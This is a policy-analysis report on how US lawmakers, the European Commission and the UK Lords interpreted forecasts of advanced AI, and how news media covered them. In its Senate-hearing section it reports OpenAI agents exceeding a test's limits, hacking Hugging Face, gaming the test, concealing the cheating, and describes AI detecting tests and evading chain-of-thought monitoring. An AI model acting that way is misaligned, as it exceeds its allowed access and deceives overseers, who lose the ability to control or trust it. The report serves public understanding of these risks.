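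Rep. Dave Min's office reprinted the AP story as *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), under a headline that included the phrase "fears of 'destruction'". Of the eight members whose contributions AP describes, only Crane asked directly about destruction. James Walkinshaw worried about federal workers putting sensitive data into chatbots, William Timmons about AI-generated pornography that uses real people's likenesses, and Yassamin Ansari about energy use and the war with Iran. Min feared "a revolution on our hands" once people in members' districts felt the effects of AI. Eric Burlison said that one company's automated factories were the closest thing to *Star Trek* he had ever seen, and later asked how a district could attract AI firms.

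John McGuire raised an unusual concern about control, that an AI system might stop American forces from taking lethal action because it had judged the action immoral. He and Crane both feared AI that people couldn't control. Making AI more obedient might reassure McGuire, but it would not necessarily reassure Crane.

AP reports no dated forecast from the panel. The only timeframe in its account came from Maxwell Frost of Florida, the subcommittee's senior Democrat. He said he had no faith that Congress would pass sensible rules and described the result: "we fast forward ten years, and the house is on fire".

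### July to September 2026

On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its most advanced models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (Kahn and Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI’s rogue hacking incident was a warning shot*). On September 8, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote in a post that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end ...". The post had more than 70 million views within about a day, according to the public broadcaster TPT. On September 12, Amodei published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he called on the industry to slow down together, and Altman and Elon Musk agreed.

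Members of Congress now had a real break-in to respond to, and they interpreted it differently. On July 30, Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, treated it as a gap in national security testing. She wanted the national laboratories and experts in cyber, biological and nuclear security to test the most advanced models, according to the committee. Senator Chris Van Hollen asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies immediate access to information about its models, Scripps News reported in *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*.

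Hawley opened an investigation and, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), gave Altman until October 1 to answer 16 questions about the attack. In his letter, Hawley also cited a forecast three Anthropic researchers had made that week, of a "greater than 10% chance" of AI killing everyone within the next decade, according to Common Dreams' *Hawley Probe Into AI Breakout Called an Important Step*. He included the event, the probability and the period, which is more than Cruz did when he repeated Musk's "10-20%". But the letter's "within the next decade", which runs to 2036, is easy to confuse with Coxon's "by the end of the decade", which means about 2030. Reuters' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face hack by rogue AI agents* attributed the viral warnings to two researchers and gave only the ten-year period.

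Cruz called the warnings "scary stuff" on television. He also shared posts that questioned whether Coxon had coordinated with nonprofits that fund liberal causes, according to *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*, a Wall Street Journal report that ran in Hindustan Times. Coxon said the decision to leave was his own. Suspecting the motives of the person who gives a warning makes it easier to do nothing, even for someone who finds the warning frightening. The report found little sign that Congress would pass a law.

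Geoffrey Hinton spoke privately to members of Congress in mid-September, apparently at the briefing that Sanders had planned for the 16th. NDTV Profit (2026), relaying NBC News, reported that when someone asked how long lawmakers had to act, he said "Maybe a year, but not much more than a year". He also said that predictions of superintelligence had fallen from perhaps 30 or 50 years to 10 or 20, and that many researchers now expected it in a few years. A listener who confused his deadline for Congress with those researchers' estimate would conclude that superintelligence would arrive in 2027, which the published remarks don't support. In those remarks, he didn't explain why Congress had only about a year if superintelligence was a few years away, though rules presumably take time to write and enforce. Hinton told reporters afterward that AI was already designing better AI and would get out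 of control "unless we do something".

The briefing was private, so the public knows Hinton's answer but almost nothing about how members interpreted it. Stan reported that the organizers had scheduled an hour for Hinton and two other speakers, which would have left little time to explain how such forecasts work.

### The Senate hearing of September 30, 2026

Hawley's subcommittee called its hearing "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks". Hawley said Altman had declined to testify. OpenAI said it had received the invitation only the Friday before and had held dozens of meetings with members in recent weeks, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

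Chris Painter, the president of METR, described the July attack on Hugging Face to the senators. OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) for a cybersecurity test. Liu (2026) reported in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* that about 1,200 of them joined a shared message board and around 700 took part in the attack. The agents had found ways to cheat on the test and spent days trying to hide it. Painter said that breaking into Hugging Face was "just an offshoot" of that effort.

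Kokotajlo said that AI writes almost all the code at Anthropic and OpenAI, and that both companies have started training it to do the rest of the research. He gave even odds that they would succeed by the end of 2028. If they did, he said, they would run swarms of agents hundreds of times larger than the one that attacked Hugging Face. He compared people's present role to that of managers with AI employees, and said they would become more like the board of a company staffed entirely by AI. They would depend on explanations written by AI, and everything would happen faster and faster.

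He then gave reasons not to trust such a company. AI systems already pursue goals that nobody gave them and sometimes hide that they are doing so. The agents in July knew that the attack was outside their assigned task. They had apparently also received some alignment training, which is meant to make AI pursue the goals its developers intend, and had done reasonably well on alignment tests. Kokotajlo said that the field was more like psychology than engineering.

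He expected the problem to become harder to see. AI systems increasingly recognize when someone is testing them, so their behavior in tests will soon reveal almost nothing about how they will act in new situations. Researchers have been able to follow much of a model's thinking by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers, but he said this was coming to an end. Systems that are superhuman at hacking could also destroy the evidence of their actions. He called automating AI research under these conditions "a recipe for disaster", because companies would be putting untrustworthy systems in charge of designing all later ones.

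Most of this argument doesn't depend on 2028. If automation came in 2035, the problems with testing would matter just as much, although researchers would have longer to solve them. It is more doubtful that detection will fail just because it is getting harder. METR was able to count the agents and their messages in July, so investigators could still see a good deal. But another witness, Marius Hobbhahn, supported the claim that detection is getting harder. He runs Apollo Research, which studies models that knowingly deceive people. When Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, asked how far off AI was from communicating in a form that people couldn't clearly interpret, Hobbhahn answered "Minus 12 months". The year before, researchers had seen an OpenAI model produce reasoning that was partly not in English and not fully understandable. Hobbhahn also said the companies could have fully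 automated AI researchers within two years. That is close to Kokotajlo's date, but "could" may mean much less than 50 percent.

The first of Kokotajlo's two recommendations was far more transparency. OpenAI had let METR investigate only one of several incidents and had given it six days on the premises. He compared this to investigating a death at Jurassic Park when the owners won't discuss the other dinosaur escapes. LaCasse's *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* reports that he wanted companies to disclose incident logs, how much of their computing power goes to alignment and control, and information that would help predict progress. These disclosures would be useful even to a senator who doubted the forecast, because they would help show whether it was right.

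His other recommendation was the cut in computing power for AI research, which he said would free capacity for customers and safety research. He told the senators they could check whether companies were slowing down by seeing whether the trend lines toward automated research at Anthropic and OpenAI bent downward. This cut would do much more harm than his first recommendation if the forecast is wrong. Reporters wrote much more about liability and China than about either proposal. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) doesn't mention Kokotajlo or his forecast.

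Hawley returned repeatedly to liability. "If you break it, you pay for it", he said, and he compared AI agents to any other product that a company makes recklessly. LaCasse reported that he told the hearing he wasn't sure AI would lead to extinction but was deeply concerned about attacks by agents. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, said existing criminal law might not be enough because hacking laws often require proof of intent, a standard legislators wrote for people. He recommended strict liability, under which a company pays whether or not it was careless, for deaths, serious injuries and damage to critical infrastructure. This would give companies a reason to prevent accidents, but it would do little about the worst outcome Kokotajlo described, in which nobody notices the problem until it is too late.

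Most of the other Republicans talked about competition. Rick Scott said repeatedly that the Chinese Communist Party "wants to destroy our way of life", and Joni Ernst said that if the United States paused, China wouldn't. Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, shared this worry and said policymakers were "between a rock and a hard place". Gallego challenged the assumption behind it, asking why a government that severely restricts the internet would let rogue agents run loose in an economy it tightly controls. Ashley Moody, a Florida Republican, asked about fraud, harm to children and incident reporting. Andy Kim, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, said voluntary commitments were no longer enough. Blumenthal said companies could simply stop being "morally bound" by the pledge they had signed at the White House the day before.

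The fifth witness, Kurt Gaudette of the industrial security firm Dragos, described a smaller danger. In an attack on a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, AI had directed the attacker toward the network that ran the equipment and tried thousands of password combinations. The attack failed because the utility had changed its default passwords. Gaudette said that AI was making attacks on such systems faster and easier, though it wasn't necessarily creating new ways to attack them.

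### Five readings of the same forecasts

Across these sessions, members interpreted the forecasts in roughly five ways.

| Reading | Members who gave it | Policy it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Tokuda, Moran, Crane | Testing, limits on development, agreements between rivals |
| Race with China | Torres, Scott, Ernst | Faster development, limits on chip exports |
| Jobs | Brown | Retraining and support for workers |
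| Corporate liability | Hawley | Lawsuits and criminal penalties |
| Film analogy | Krishnamoorthi, Burlison | Depends on the film |

Representative Ritchie Torres told the June 2025 hearing that the first country to reach superintelligence would probably become the superpower of the 21st century. His prediction assumes the country would control the superintelligence. Representative Shontel Brown asked how to keep workers in her Ohio district from being left behind. Clark talked about investing in workers and spreading the technology. Beall said only at the end of the hearing that people might become "unemployable", in which case retraining wouldn't help much.

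Film analogies are more varied than the other readings. Krishnamoorthi used a film to explain loss of control, while Burlison used one to praise a factory. Kokotajlo's comparison with Jurassic Park was mainly about inspectors and what the owners let them see. A film can quickly give people a picture of a danger they have never experienced, but its plot can include events that nobody has forecast. Krishnamoorthi's clip had an army in it, although nobody at these hearings forecast a war with an army of robots.

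Many members interpreted the forecasts in several ways at once. Hawley cited a forecast of extinction in his letter and proposed product liability as the remedy. Peters took the danger seriously but feared losing to China. Blumenthal supported Hawley's bill for a federal testing program. The "adverse AI incidents" it covers include loss of control, a foreign adversary turning a system into a weapon, and serious harm to labor markets and economic competition.

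It is consistent to hold several readings at once, because AI could cause all of these problems. But the remedies can conflict, since fear of losing control is a reason to slow down and fear of China is a reason to speed up. According to LaCasse, Kokotajlo argued that limiting research at American companies could also slow China's progress. Mahnken had unintentionally supported this argument in 2025, when he said that China was a "fast follower" whose innovation draws on that of others. If he is right, some of what American companies discover helps China catch up. How much it helps is an empirical question that deserves more attention than general warnings that China won't pause.

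### Did Congress come to understand the forecasts better?

After the June 2025 hearing, Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* said that lawmakers had shown an awareness that "would have been unthinkable just months ago". The forecaster Peter Wildeford called it the most serious discussion of AGI in congressional history. Some evidence supports them. In 2023, AI that improves itself came up only briefly before Booker changed the subject, but in 2025 Moran raised automated AI research himself and asked follow-up questions. Blumenthal had guessed in 2023 that a threat to humanity's existence might mean unemployment, while Tokuda's question clearly referred to human survival.

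*Transformer*, a newsletter concerned about the risks of AI, chose striking quotations from the hearing, such as Dusty Johnson of South Dakota saying that the testimony had probably "scared the hell out of" many members. Mowshowitz's longer account shows that Johnson also worried about losing the race and asked whether safety would slow the country down. Of the 14 members whose questions Mowshowitz describes, four by a generous count (Krishnamoorthi, Dunn, Tokuda and Moran) asked about AI acting against its makers' wishes. Mowshowitz shares the newsletter's concern about AI, but thought most of the hearing was about beating China. *Transformer* also acknowledged the focus on China, and admitted that its optimism might be "wishful thinking".

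Other hearings from the period make the change look smaller, because they suggest that a few memorable exchanges about superintelligence didn't set the agenda for Congress as a whole. In September 2025, a House Judiciary subcommittee debated whether federal law should override state AI laws, and Republican witnesses argued that states could stifle innovation, according to Akin Gump's *AI Hearings* (2025). On June 4, 2026, a speaker at a House cybersecurity hearing warned that Chinese models could become "the default foundation of the global digital economy", according to Tech Policy Press' *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*. A week later, a witness at a Senate Banking Committee hearing on innovation, affordability and "American Dominance" warned of the industry's risks to the economy, according to AI Now Institute's *AI Now Co-Executive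 Director Sarah Myers West Testifies Before Senate Banking Committee* (2026).

Agreeing with a forecast is also different from understanding it. Atkinson may understand the forecasts and still think that AI won't kill everyone. A better test of understanding is whether a member can say what event a forecast describes, how likely it is and what it depends on. Hawley's letter covered the first two well. Gallego asked about a specific technical change, when it would happen and how anyone could monitor the result. In the published accounts of the September hearing, no senator asks Kokotajlo how he arrived at 50 percent, or whether Hobbhahn's "could" meant the same thing.

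Hawley and Blumenthal offer the best comparison over time because both took part in the 2023 hearings and the September 2026 hearing. In 2023, Hawley most feared that a few corporations would control AI. In 2026, he opposed an antitrust exemption that would let AI companies "collude" and wanted them to pay for the damage they caused. His main concern had hardly changed, although he could now cite a real attack. Blumenthal already wanted a regulator before he heard Amodei's forecast in 2023, and he still wanted binding rules three years later. Both men knew more about AI by then, but most of their proposals followed from what they already believed about companies and regulation.

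## Parliaments and governments outside the United States

In 2025 the European Commission had to say where it got a forecast about AI, which members of the US Congress rarely have to do. Its president, Ursula von der Leyen, had repeated the forecast in public, and a civil liberties group asked for her evidence. The Commission is the executive of the European Union (EU) and drafts its laws, so its expectations about AI can affect budgets and rules in 27 countries. Von der Leyen has brought up extinction, human-level reasoning and self-improving AI in three speeches since 2023, each time to argue for something different.

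### Von der Leyen on extinction, 2023

In her State of the Union address to the European Parliament on September 13, 2023, von der Leyen (2023) read out the Center for AI Safety's sentence about extinction and attributed it to "hundreds of leading AI developers, academics and experts". The sentence gives no timeframe, but she added that AI was moving faster than even its developers had expected, so there was a "narrowing window of opportunity" to guide it.

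She then urged the Parliament and the member states to adopt the AI Act quickly, though the Commission had drafted that law in 2021, two years before the statement. She also opened European supercomputers to AI startups, which was more likely to speed up AI development than slow it. The proposal that most directly addressed the warning was a global body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reviews climate science for governments. It would cover the benefits of AI as well as the risks, and include technology companies as well as scientists.

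AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* treats the speech as a turning point, because Commission documents as late as 2021 hadn't listed societal collapse among the risks of AI. It argues that the industry uses such fears to distract from proven harms. That may be true of the industry, but it describes this speech poorly, since von der Leyen's first demand was a law mostly about present uses of AI, such as screening job applicants.

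### "Already next year"

Twenty months later, von der Leyen (2025) gave a date for AI approaching human reasoning. In *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference*, she argued that the EU's long-term budget was too rigid because 90 percent of it was allocated from the start. Her first example was AI, and her next was storms and floods. When governments negotiated the current budget, she said, "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050", and now "we expect this to happen already next year".

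She was talking about planning, not danger. Her argument didn't need the date, because a flexible budget is useful whether AI approaches human reasoning in 2026 or in 2050. If an expectation can move by about 24 years between one budget and the next, the new expectation also deserves some doubt, and she said in her next sentence that nobody could determine where innovation would lead by the end of the next budget.

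She also didn't say whose forecast it was. In 2023 she had told the Parliament who was giving the warning, but in 2025 she said "we expect". The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) requested the documents behind the forecast and got a reply about three months later. According to L'Indipendente's *La Commissione Europea si allinea ufficialmente alla voce delle Big Tech* (2025), the Commission said it had relied on its staff's professional knowledge and on scientific literature, and it named four experts: Bengio, Amodei, Altman and Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia.

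These four had not agreed on 2026. Amodei's estimate was the closest, at 2026 or 2027. Altman thought AGI would probably arrive by January 2029, when the current US president's term ends, and Huang had said in 2024 that AI would pass human tests within five years. Bengio had said it could take decades. The Commission therefore seems to have taken the earliest date in the group and presented it as its own expectation, much as Blumenthal had attributed one short timeline to three witnesses in 2023.

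Some of the apparent jump from 2050 may come from a change of sources. The 2023 survey of AI researchers still had a median of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task. That milestone is much harder than approaching human reasoning, so the two dates can't be compared directly, but the survey suggests that some experts still held views close to the 2050 date. Bengio had also chaired the *International AI Safety Report*, which appeared in January 2025 and was the closest equivalent to the panel von der Leyen had asked for. It gave no single date and described experts as divided over whether progress would be slow, rapid or extremely rapid.

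### The scientists' letter and the Commission's answer

On November 10, 2025, the ICCL published an open letter in which 73 scientists asked von der Leyen to withdraw the claim. By November 14, more than 200 academics had signed. A Czech blog post, *AI a velká očekávání (4)* (2025), reprints the central passage, in which the signatories called the company heads' predictions "marketing statements driven by profit-motive and ideology" and said that repeating them damaged the Commission's credibility during a speculative bubble. RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment* reported that they also wanted her to have the companies' claims evaluated and to seek impartial evidence. CADE's *Scientists urge European Commission to retract “unscientific” AI claims* adds that the Commission's staff need to be able to judge what vendors tell them, because the Commission both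 regulates AI systems and buys them.

The complaint about sourcing is strong, because three of the four named experts run companies that gain from high expectations and the Commission hadn't told its audience that. Their financial interest is a good reason to check their predictions, but it doesn't show that the predictions are wrong. The reprinted passage also leaves out the fourth expert, Bengio, who had no company to promote and whose inclusion makes the Commission look somewhat better. The signatories also contrasted the predictions with "empirical evidence and formal proof", but nobody can formally prove a forecast about next year's technology.

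The claim also changed as people argued about it. Von der Leyen had said "approach", but MLex's *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement* (2025) summarized her as claiming that AI "would reach human-level reasoning", which is a stronger claim. The Commission's spokesperson instead weakened it, telling RTÉ that the Commission was not predicting human-level AI next year and was saying only that progress was faster than older forecasts had suggested. The spokesperson added, "Responsible planning is not guessing the future, it's preparing for different scenarios". That fairly summarizes the speech's purpose, but it is not what the disputed sentence says, and the spokesperson neither defended nor withdrew that sentence.

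Nobody in the dispute proposed a test for "approaching human reasoning", so it is hard to say who was right. According to Kokotajlo, AI was writing almost all the code at Anthropic and OpenAI by September 2026. Von der Leyen could reasonably cite this as evidence for her claim, and a cognitive scientist who signed the letter could reasonably answer that coding is only one part of human reasoning.

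It is also unclear whether the four experts were her sources. The ICCL noticed that at least one link in the Commission's reply had come from ChatGPT and complained to the European Ombudsman on transparency grounds, according to RTÉ's *ICCL files complaint against European Commission over use of ChatGPT*. The Commission said that its staff use AI under guidelines and with human oversight. If an official used a chatbot to look for supporting statements after the request arrived, then the list is a justification put together later, and the speechwriter may have got the date from somewhere else, such as a newspaper or a conversation. The link doesn't prove this, and only a draft of the speech with notes on its sources could settle it.

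Shrishak and Birhane (2025) argue in *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course* that the expectation had already entered policy. Kris Shrishak works at the ICCL and signed the letter. The paper quotes the Commission's AI Continent plan of April 2025, which expected the next generation of models to bring a leap "towards Artificial General Intelligence". The plan came a month before the budget speech, so von der Leyen was not the first in the Commission to expect something like this, although the quoted line gives no year. The paper's evidence on costs is less convincing, because the Commission paid Amazon and Microsoft the nearly €200 million it cites for cloud services between 2020 and 2024, and those payments can't have resulted from a forecast made in 2025.

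Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, made a similar claim, saying that machines now surpass humans in intelligence for the first time. He endorsed Huang in the same speech and gave no evidence. Wildberger went further than von der Leyen because he described as a present fact what the company heads were still predicting.

### "Pace the frontier", 2026

Von der Leyen's State of the Union address of September 16, 2026 came two months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and four days after Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. She described agents that had escaped their test environments or inserted malicious code, and treated these incidents as an early sign of worse to come, according to Help Net Security's *Self-improving AI should slow down, von der Leyen tells EU lawmakers* (2026). She predicted that models in development would allow hacking "on a level we never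 thought possible" and that adversaries would have them "soon", but gave no more specific date.

Von der Leyen relied on the companies again for the danger of self-improving AI. She said the heads of the most advanced ones, whom she didn't name, "tell us that it is time to slow down on the self-recursive models", apparently meaning recursive self-improvement, and that if the developers were clear, governments should be too. *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means for Europe's Tech* (Soares and Jahangir, 2026) quotes Cori Crider of the Future of Tech Institute, who heard Amodei's rhetoric "being copied almost wholesale". The 2025 letter's objection applies here too, but with less force. Calling for a slowdown goes against a company's interests, at least in the short run, although a leading company might also gain if its rivals had to slow down too. There was also a real attack this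 time, which people could examine without trusting any chief executive.

Her response was modest compared with the warning. The European Commission's *State of the Union 2026* (2026) lists a meeting with the main AI companies on how Europe could "support ongoing industry efforts to pace the frontier". It also lists joint work with other countries on testing and early warning. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told Soares and Jahangir that Brussels still had no clear red lines, and no answer to what Europe would do if a company couldn't show that people would stay in control of a system. Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory, which monitors lobbying, found it ironic that she praised guardrails after the Commission had worked with the industry to loosen its digital rules.

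The rest of von der Leyen's AI policy seems to assume slower progress. She told the Parliament that Europe didn't need to develop frontier technology to get the most value from it, and promised initiatives for sectors such as health, transport and farming. This makes sense if AI spreads through the economy as earlier technologies did. If self-improving systems are about to pull far ahead of everything else, it matters much more who controls them, and expertise in precision agriculture would do little to make up for lacking that control. Nicole Lemke of the think tank interface made a milder version of this point to Soares and Jahangir, warning that expertise at the frontier compounds. In a video message to the Adopt AI Summit, reported in Calea Europeană's *Von der Leyen* (2026), von der Leyen said the biggest obstacle would be how societies adapt, not the technology. She asked for clear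 rules and human control, but the reported remarks were mostly about adoption.

### The United Kingdom's scenarios and the Lords' report

In October 2023 the British government published *Future Risks of Frontier AI*, which its Government Office for Science, an office that advises ministers, wrote for the international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. The staff began with five things they couldn't predict: how capable AI would become, who would own it and have access to it, how well safety measures would work, how widely people would use it, and how far countries would cooperate. They then combined different answers to these questions into five scenarios for 2030.

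In one scenario, capable systems that anyone can download act with surprising autonomy. In another, narrower AI disrupts jobs and provokes a backlash, and in a third, many moderately capable systems lead to a wave of crime and misuse. A fourth has a system so general that nobody can test it for every use. In the last, called "AI Disappoints", progress is slow and investors lose interest.

A single story like *AI 2027* naturally leads readers to ask whether it will come true, while five contradictory ones make it more natural to ask which policies would help in most of them. The office stressed that its scenarios weren't predictions. It also said that there wasn't enough evidence to rule out an existential threat from future AI, and that many experts thought such a threat very unlikely. Because the office gave no probabilities, however, a minister could treat all five scenarios as equally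 likely, or plan only for the one that suited existing policy.

The Communications and Digital Committee of the House of Lords, the UK's unelected upper house, estimated how likely the dangers were. Over an inquiry of several months, it heard 41 witnesses and received more than 900 pages of written evidence. Its February 2024 report, *Large Language Models and Generative AI*, distinguishes catastrophe from existential risk, which US senators had often treated as one. The committee defined a catastrophe as thousands of deaths in the UK and tens of billions in damage, and thought this unlikely within three years, though it couldn't rule it out. It wrote that existential risks would almost certainly not materialize within three years and were "highly likely" not to do so within a decade.

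They concluded that fears that AI threatens human existence were exaggerated and shouldn't distract the government from nearer problems such as cheaper cyberattacks and fraud. But they also asked the government's AI Safety Institute to work out which warning signs would precede a catastrophe, and wanted mandatory safety tests for the riskiest models. Both requests make sense if they thought a catastrophe was unlikely but weren't sure.

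The committee's wording may be less reassuring than its members intended. On the scale that British intelligence analysts use, "highly likely" means about 80 to 90 percent. By that scale, the committee left a 10 to 20 percent chance of an existential disaster within ten years. That is about the chance Musk had given Cruz, and fear of it would not be exaggerated. The members probably meant a much smaller chance.

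Other British parliamentarians took a very different view. By December 2025, more than 100 had signed a short statement by ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence. It said that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security" and asked the government to keep its promise of binding rules for the most powerful AI. One supporter, the former defense secretary Des Browne, compared the danger to the arrival of nuclear weapons. The statement doesn't say when superintelligence might arrive or how likely that is, so members could sign whether they expected it in 2027 or 2060. The number of signatures is therefore much better evidence of support for regulation than of belief in any timeline. Similarly, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill in September 2026, but its members didn't have to expect superintelligence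 to support one, because such a bill would also address harms that people already suffer.

### Does the procedure matter?

The Lords gave each danger its own definition and time limit, which no US senator did in the hearings of 2023. This is probably because a Lords committee has to agree on a text. Whoever drafts a paragraph on catastrophic risk has to decide what counts as a catastrophe and over what period, because a colleague will object if it is vague. Committee members also read written submissions and question witnesses over many weeks. They publish the evidence along with their conclusions, and the government then replies. A senator in 2023 had seven minutes for questions and never had to reconcile the answers with what other witnesses told someone else.

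Altman and Amodei briefed the UN Security Council in September 2026. Council members usually respond to briefings with prepared statements, which makes it hard for them to ask how a speaker arrived at a predicted date.

The records fit the view that procedure changes how lawmakers interpret a forecast, but they are weak evidence for it. The Lords reported before any AI agent had broken into a company, which made a calm conclusion easier to reach. Unlike senators, they also don't face voters. A better test would have the same people consider the same forecast twice, first in short turns and then in a written inquiry.

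The EU's rules on access to documents offer the clearest example of a procedure having an effect. They forced the Commission to name the people behind the phrase "we expect". Without those rules, the public would probably never have learned that three of the four ran AI or chip companies. Getting the answer took about three months, though a member of parliament could have asked for it in one sentence.

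## How news coverage carries the forecasts

Extinction was a minor theme in English-language news about the harms of AI from January 2022 to October 2024. For *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos collected articles from that period by outlets in 27 countries. They used the language model GPT-4o to find articles that reported effects of AI, then to summarize and categorize any harms. Of the 16,312 articles that reported a harm, 7.24 percent mentioned an existential risk, a category that included extinction, loss of control and AI that works against human interests. Societal risks such as job losses and political deception appeared in 50.6 percent, and legal and rights-related risks such as discrimination in 32.9 percent.

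The 7 percent is a rough figure. Two of the researchers sorted 1,060 of the summaries by hand and found that GPT-4o had put about 15 percent in a plainly wrong category. Paywalls and dead links kept the team from reading almost three quarters of the articles they had found. They also counted an article that mentions extinction in one sentence the same as an article entirely about it. Their sample ends before *AI 2027* and the events of summer 2026, so the share may be much higher now.

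The categories a study uses can affect its estimates even more than how accurately it sorts articles into them. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), by the same researchers, examined articles from six countries over the same period but used seven risk categories, with no separate one for existential risk. Extinction falls under "AI system safety, failures and limitations", together with chatbots that make mistakes. In the United States, 20 percent of the articles that reported harms fell into this category. Anyone who cited that figure as the share of coverage about dangerous AI would be giving nearly three times the other study's estimate.

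Within the category, left-leaning American outlets wrote about the crude safeguards on ChatGPT, while right-leaning ones concentrated on AI that could cause mass harm or extinction. This observation is based on examples rather than a count, and fewer than 500 of the American articles came from the outlets furthest to the right. In the 27-country study, existential risks appeared in 9.1 percent of articles from right-biased outlets and 6.8 percent of those from left-biased ones. The difference is small enough that sorting errors could explain much of it.

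Older coverage was even less concerned with the distant future. For *Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026), three trained students coded 208 articles from *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and *The Wall Street Journal*. The articles were from the year to June 2022, before ChatGPT, when coverage of AI was in a slump. The newspapers emphasized everyday uses and current effects over speculation. They were more positive when the only people they cited on an AI tool were its developers or vendors, which is a reason to check whom else an article quotes when a company head makes a forecast. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes a study of newspapers in the United States, the Netherlands and Brazil up to September 2023, which also found the reporting more critical than its reputation suggests.

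None of these studies shows whether journalists kept a forecast's probability, date and conditions. Vicsek and colleagues told their coders to ignore whether an article presented a harm as possible or certain, unless it called the harm unlikely. That was reasonable for a study of hype, but it means their results omit the distinction most important to this report.

### Did extinction crowd out present harms?

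In mid-2023, many critics said that talk of extinction was drawing attention away from harms that AI was already causing. They included Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, and the editors of *Nature*. Neither they nor the people who disagreed with them offered much evidence. Late that year, a researcher in AI governance looked for some. He disclosed that he was closer to the people worried about existential risk, and he used five indicators:

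- **Policy.** President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses, and members of Congress introduced bills on deepfakes and workers' rights. On the other side, three of the four roundtables on risk at the British AI safety summit were about subjects related to existential risk.
- **Searches.** Google searches for most critics of present harms, and for the organizations they work with, held steady or rose after the warnings of spring 2023.
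- **Followers.** These critics gained followers on Twitter faster than before.
- **Funding.** The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, more than any of its earlier grants to the group.
- **Climate change.** He considered whether distant climate dangers had distracted people from nearer environmental problems such as habitat loss, and thought that they might have.

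He concluded that attention to existential risk had probably not reduced attention to present harms so far. The search data are the most informative part because he tried to separate the effect of interest in existential risk from that of the general boom in AI. When searches for existential risk rose by one standard deviation (a typical fluctuation), searches for copyright fell by an estimated 0.3 and searches for "AI ethics" by 0.1, though the uncertainty range for "AI ethics" only just excluded zero. Searches for the Algorithmic Justice League rose by 0.3. Most of the other effects were too small to distinguish from zero.

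This evidence is early, and he called each part weak. His model assumes that no hidden cause drove several kinds of searches at once, which he admitted was unrealistic. Foundations also take months to decide on grants, so money awarded in August 2023 may reflect decisions made before the warnings. Above all, interest in AI rose so quickly in 2023 that present harms could have gained attention and still received less than they would have without the talk of extinction. None of the five indicators measured newspaper space. Hoes and Gilardi later tested the claim in experiments and also found no distraction, according to the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*.

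### Three stories about the future

Some scholars study the stories behind the coverage instead of counting articles. They use Sheila Jasanoff's term "sociotechnical imaginaries" for shared pictures of the future that steer institutions. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) applies the idea to AI risk and distinguishes three groups of storytellers. The first group warns of extinction and wants strict global limits. The second, the accelerationists, expects AI to bring abundance and sees regulation as the threat. The third, critical scholars, emphasizes surveillance, exploited workers and racial bias, and wants the affected communities to have power over the technology.

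Oldenburg and Papyshev analyze one text from each group: a problem statement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the investor Marc Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, and the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute. They ask what future each text promotes, who wins and loses in it, how the text presents science, and how much it implies people can still change.

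A close reading like this can reveal a text's assumptions. It explains, for example, why Andreessen and the institute warning of extinction can agree that AI will be immensely powerful and still want opposite laws. But three manifestos can't show what most members of each group believe or whether any government adopted a story. They therefore can't establish that a vision is collectively held and stabilized by institutions, as Jasanoff's definition requires.

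One of the paper's main claims also fits its evidence poorly. Oldenburg and Papyshev say that all three stories treat the path of AI as predetermined, and that this narrows the policies people consider. Yet two of the texts describe a future that people can still choose. The first calls for an international "off switch", and the third says that communities can refuse harmful systems.

In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) combine a computer analysis of millions of newspaper articles and social media posts with 57 interviews with AI professionals. They identify whether to slow AI down or speed it up as one of three main debates, and warn that nuanced positions are hard to promote when people default to a familiar frame. This could explain why forecasts lose their hedges in news coverage, but the study was exploratory, so the explanation remains a hypothesis.

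### "Half of AI researchers"

In 2022, the research group AI Impacts contacted about 4,270 people who had published at two leading machine learning conferences, and 738 of them (17 percent) responded. AI Impacts asked a random subset for the probability that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The median answer among the 162 people who responded to this question was 10 percent. The later, famous claim about "half of AI researchers" therefore refers to about 81 people who gave a probability of at least 10 percent.

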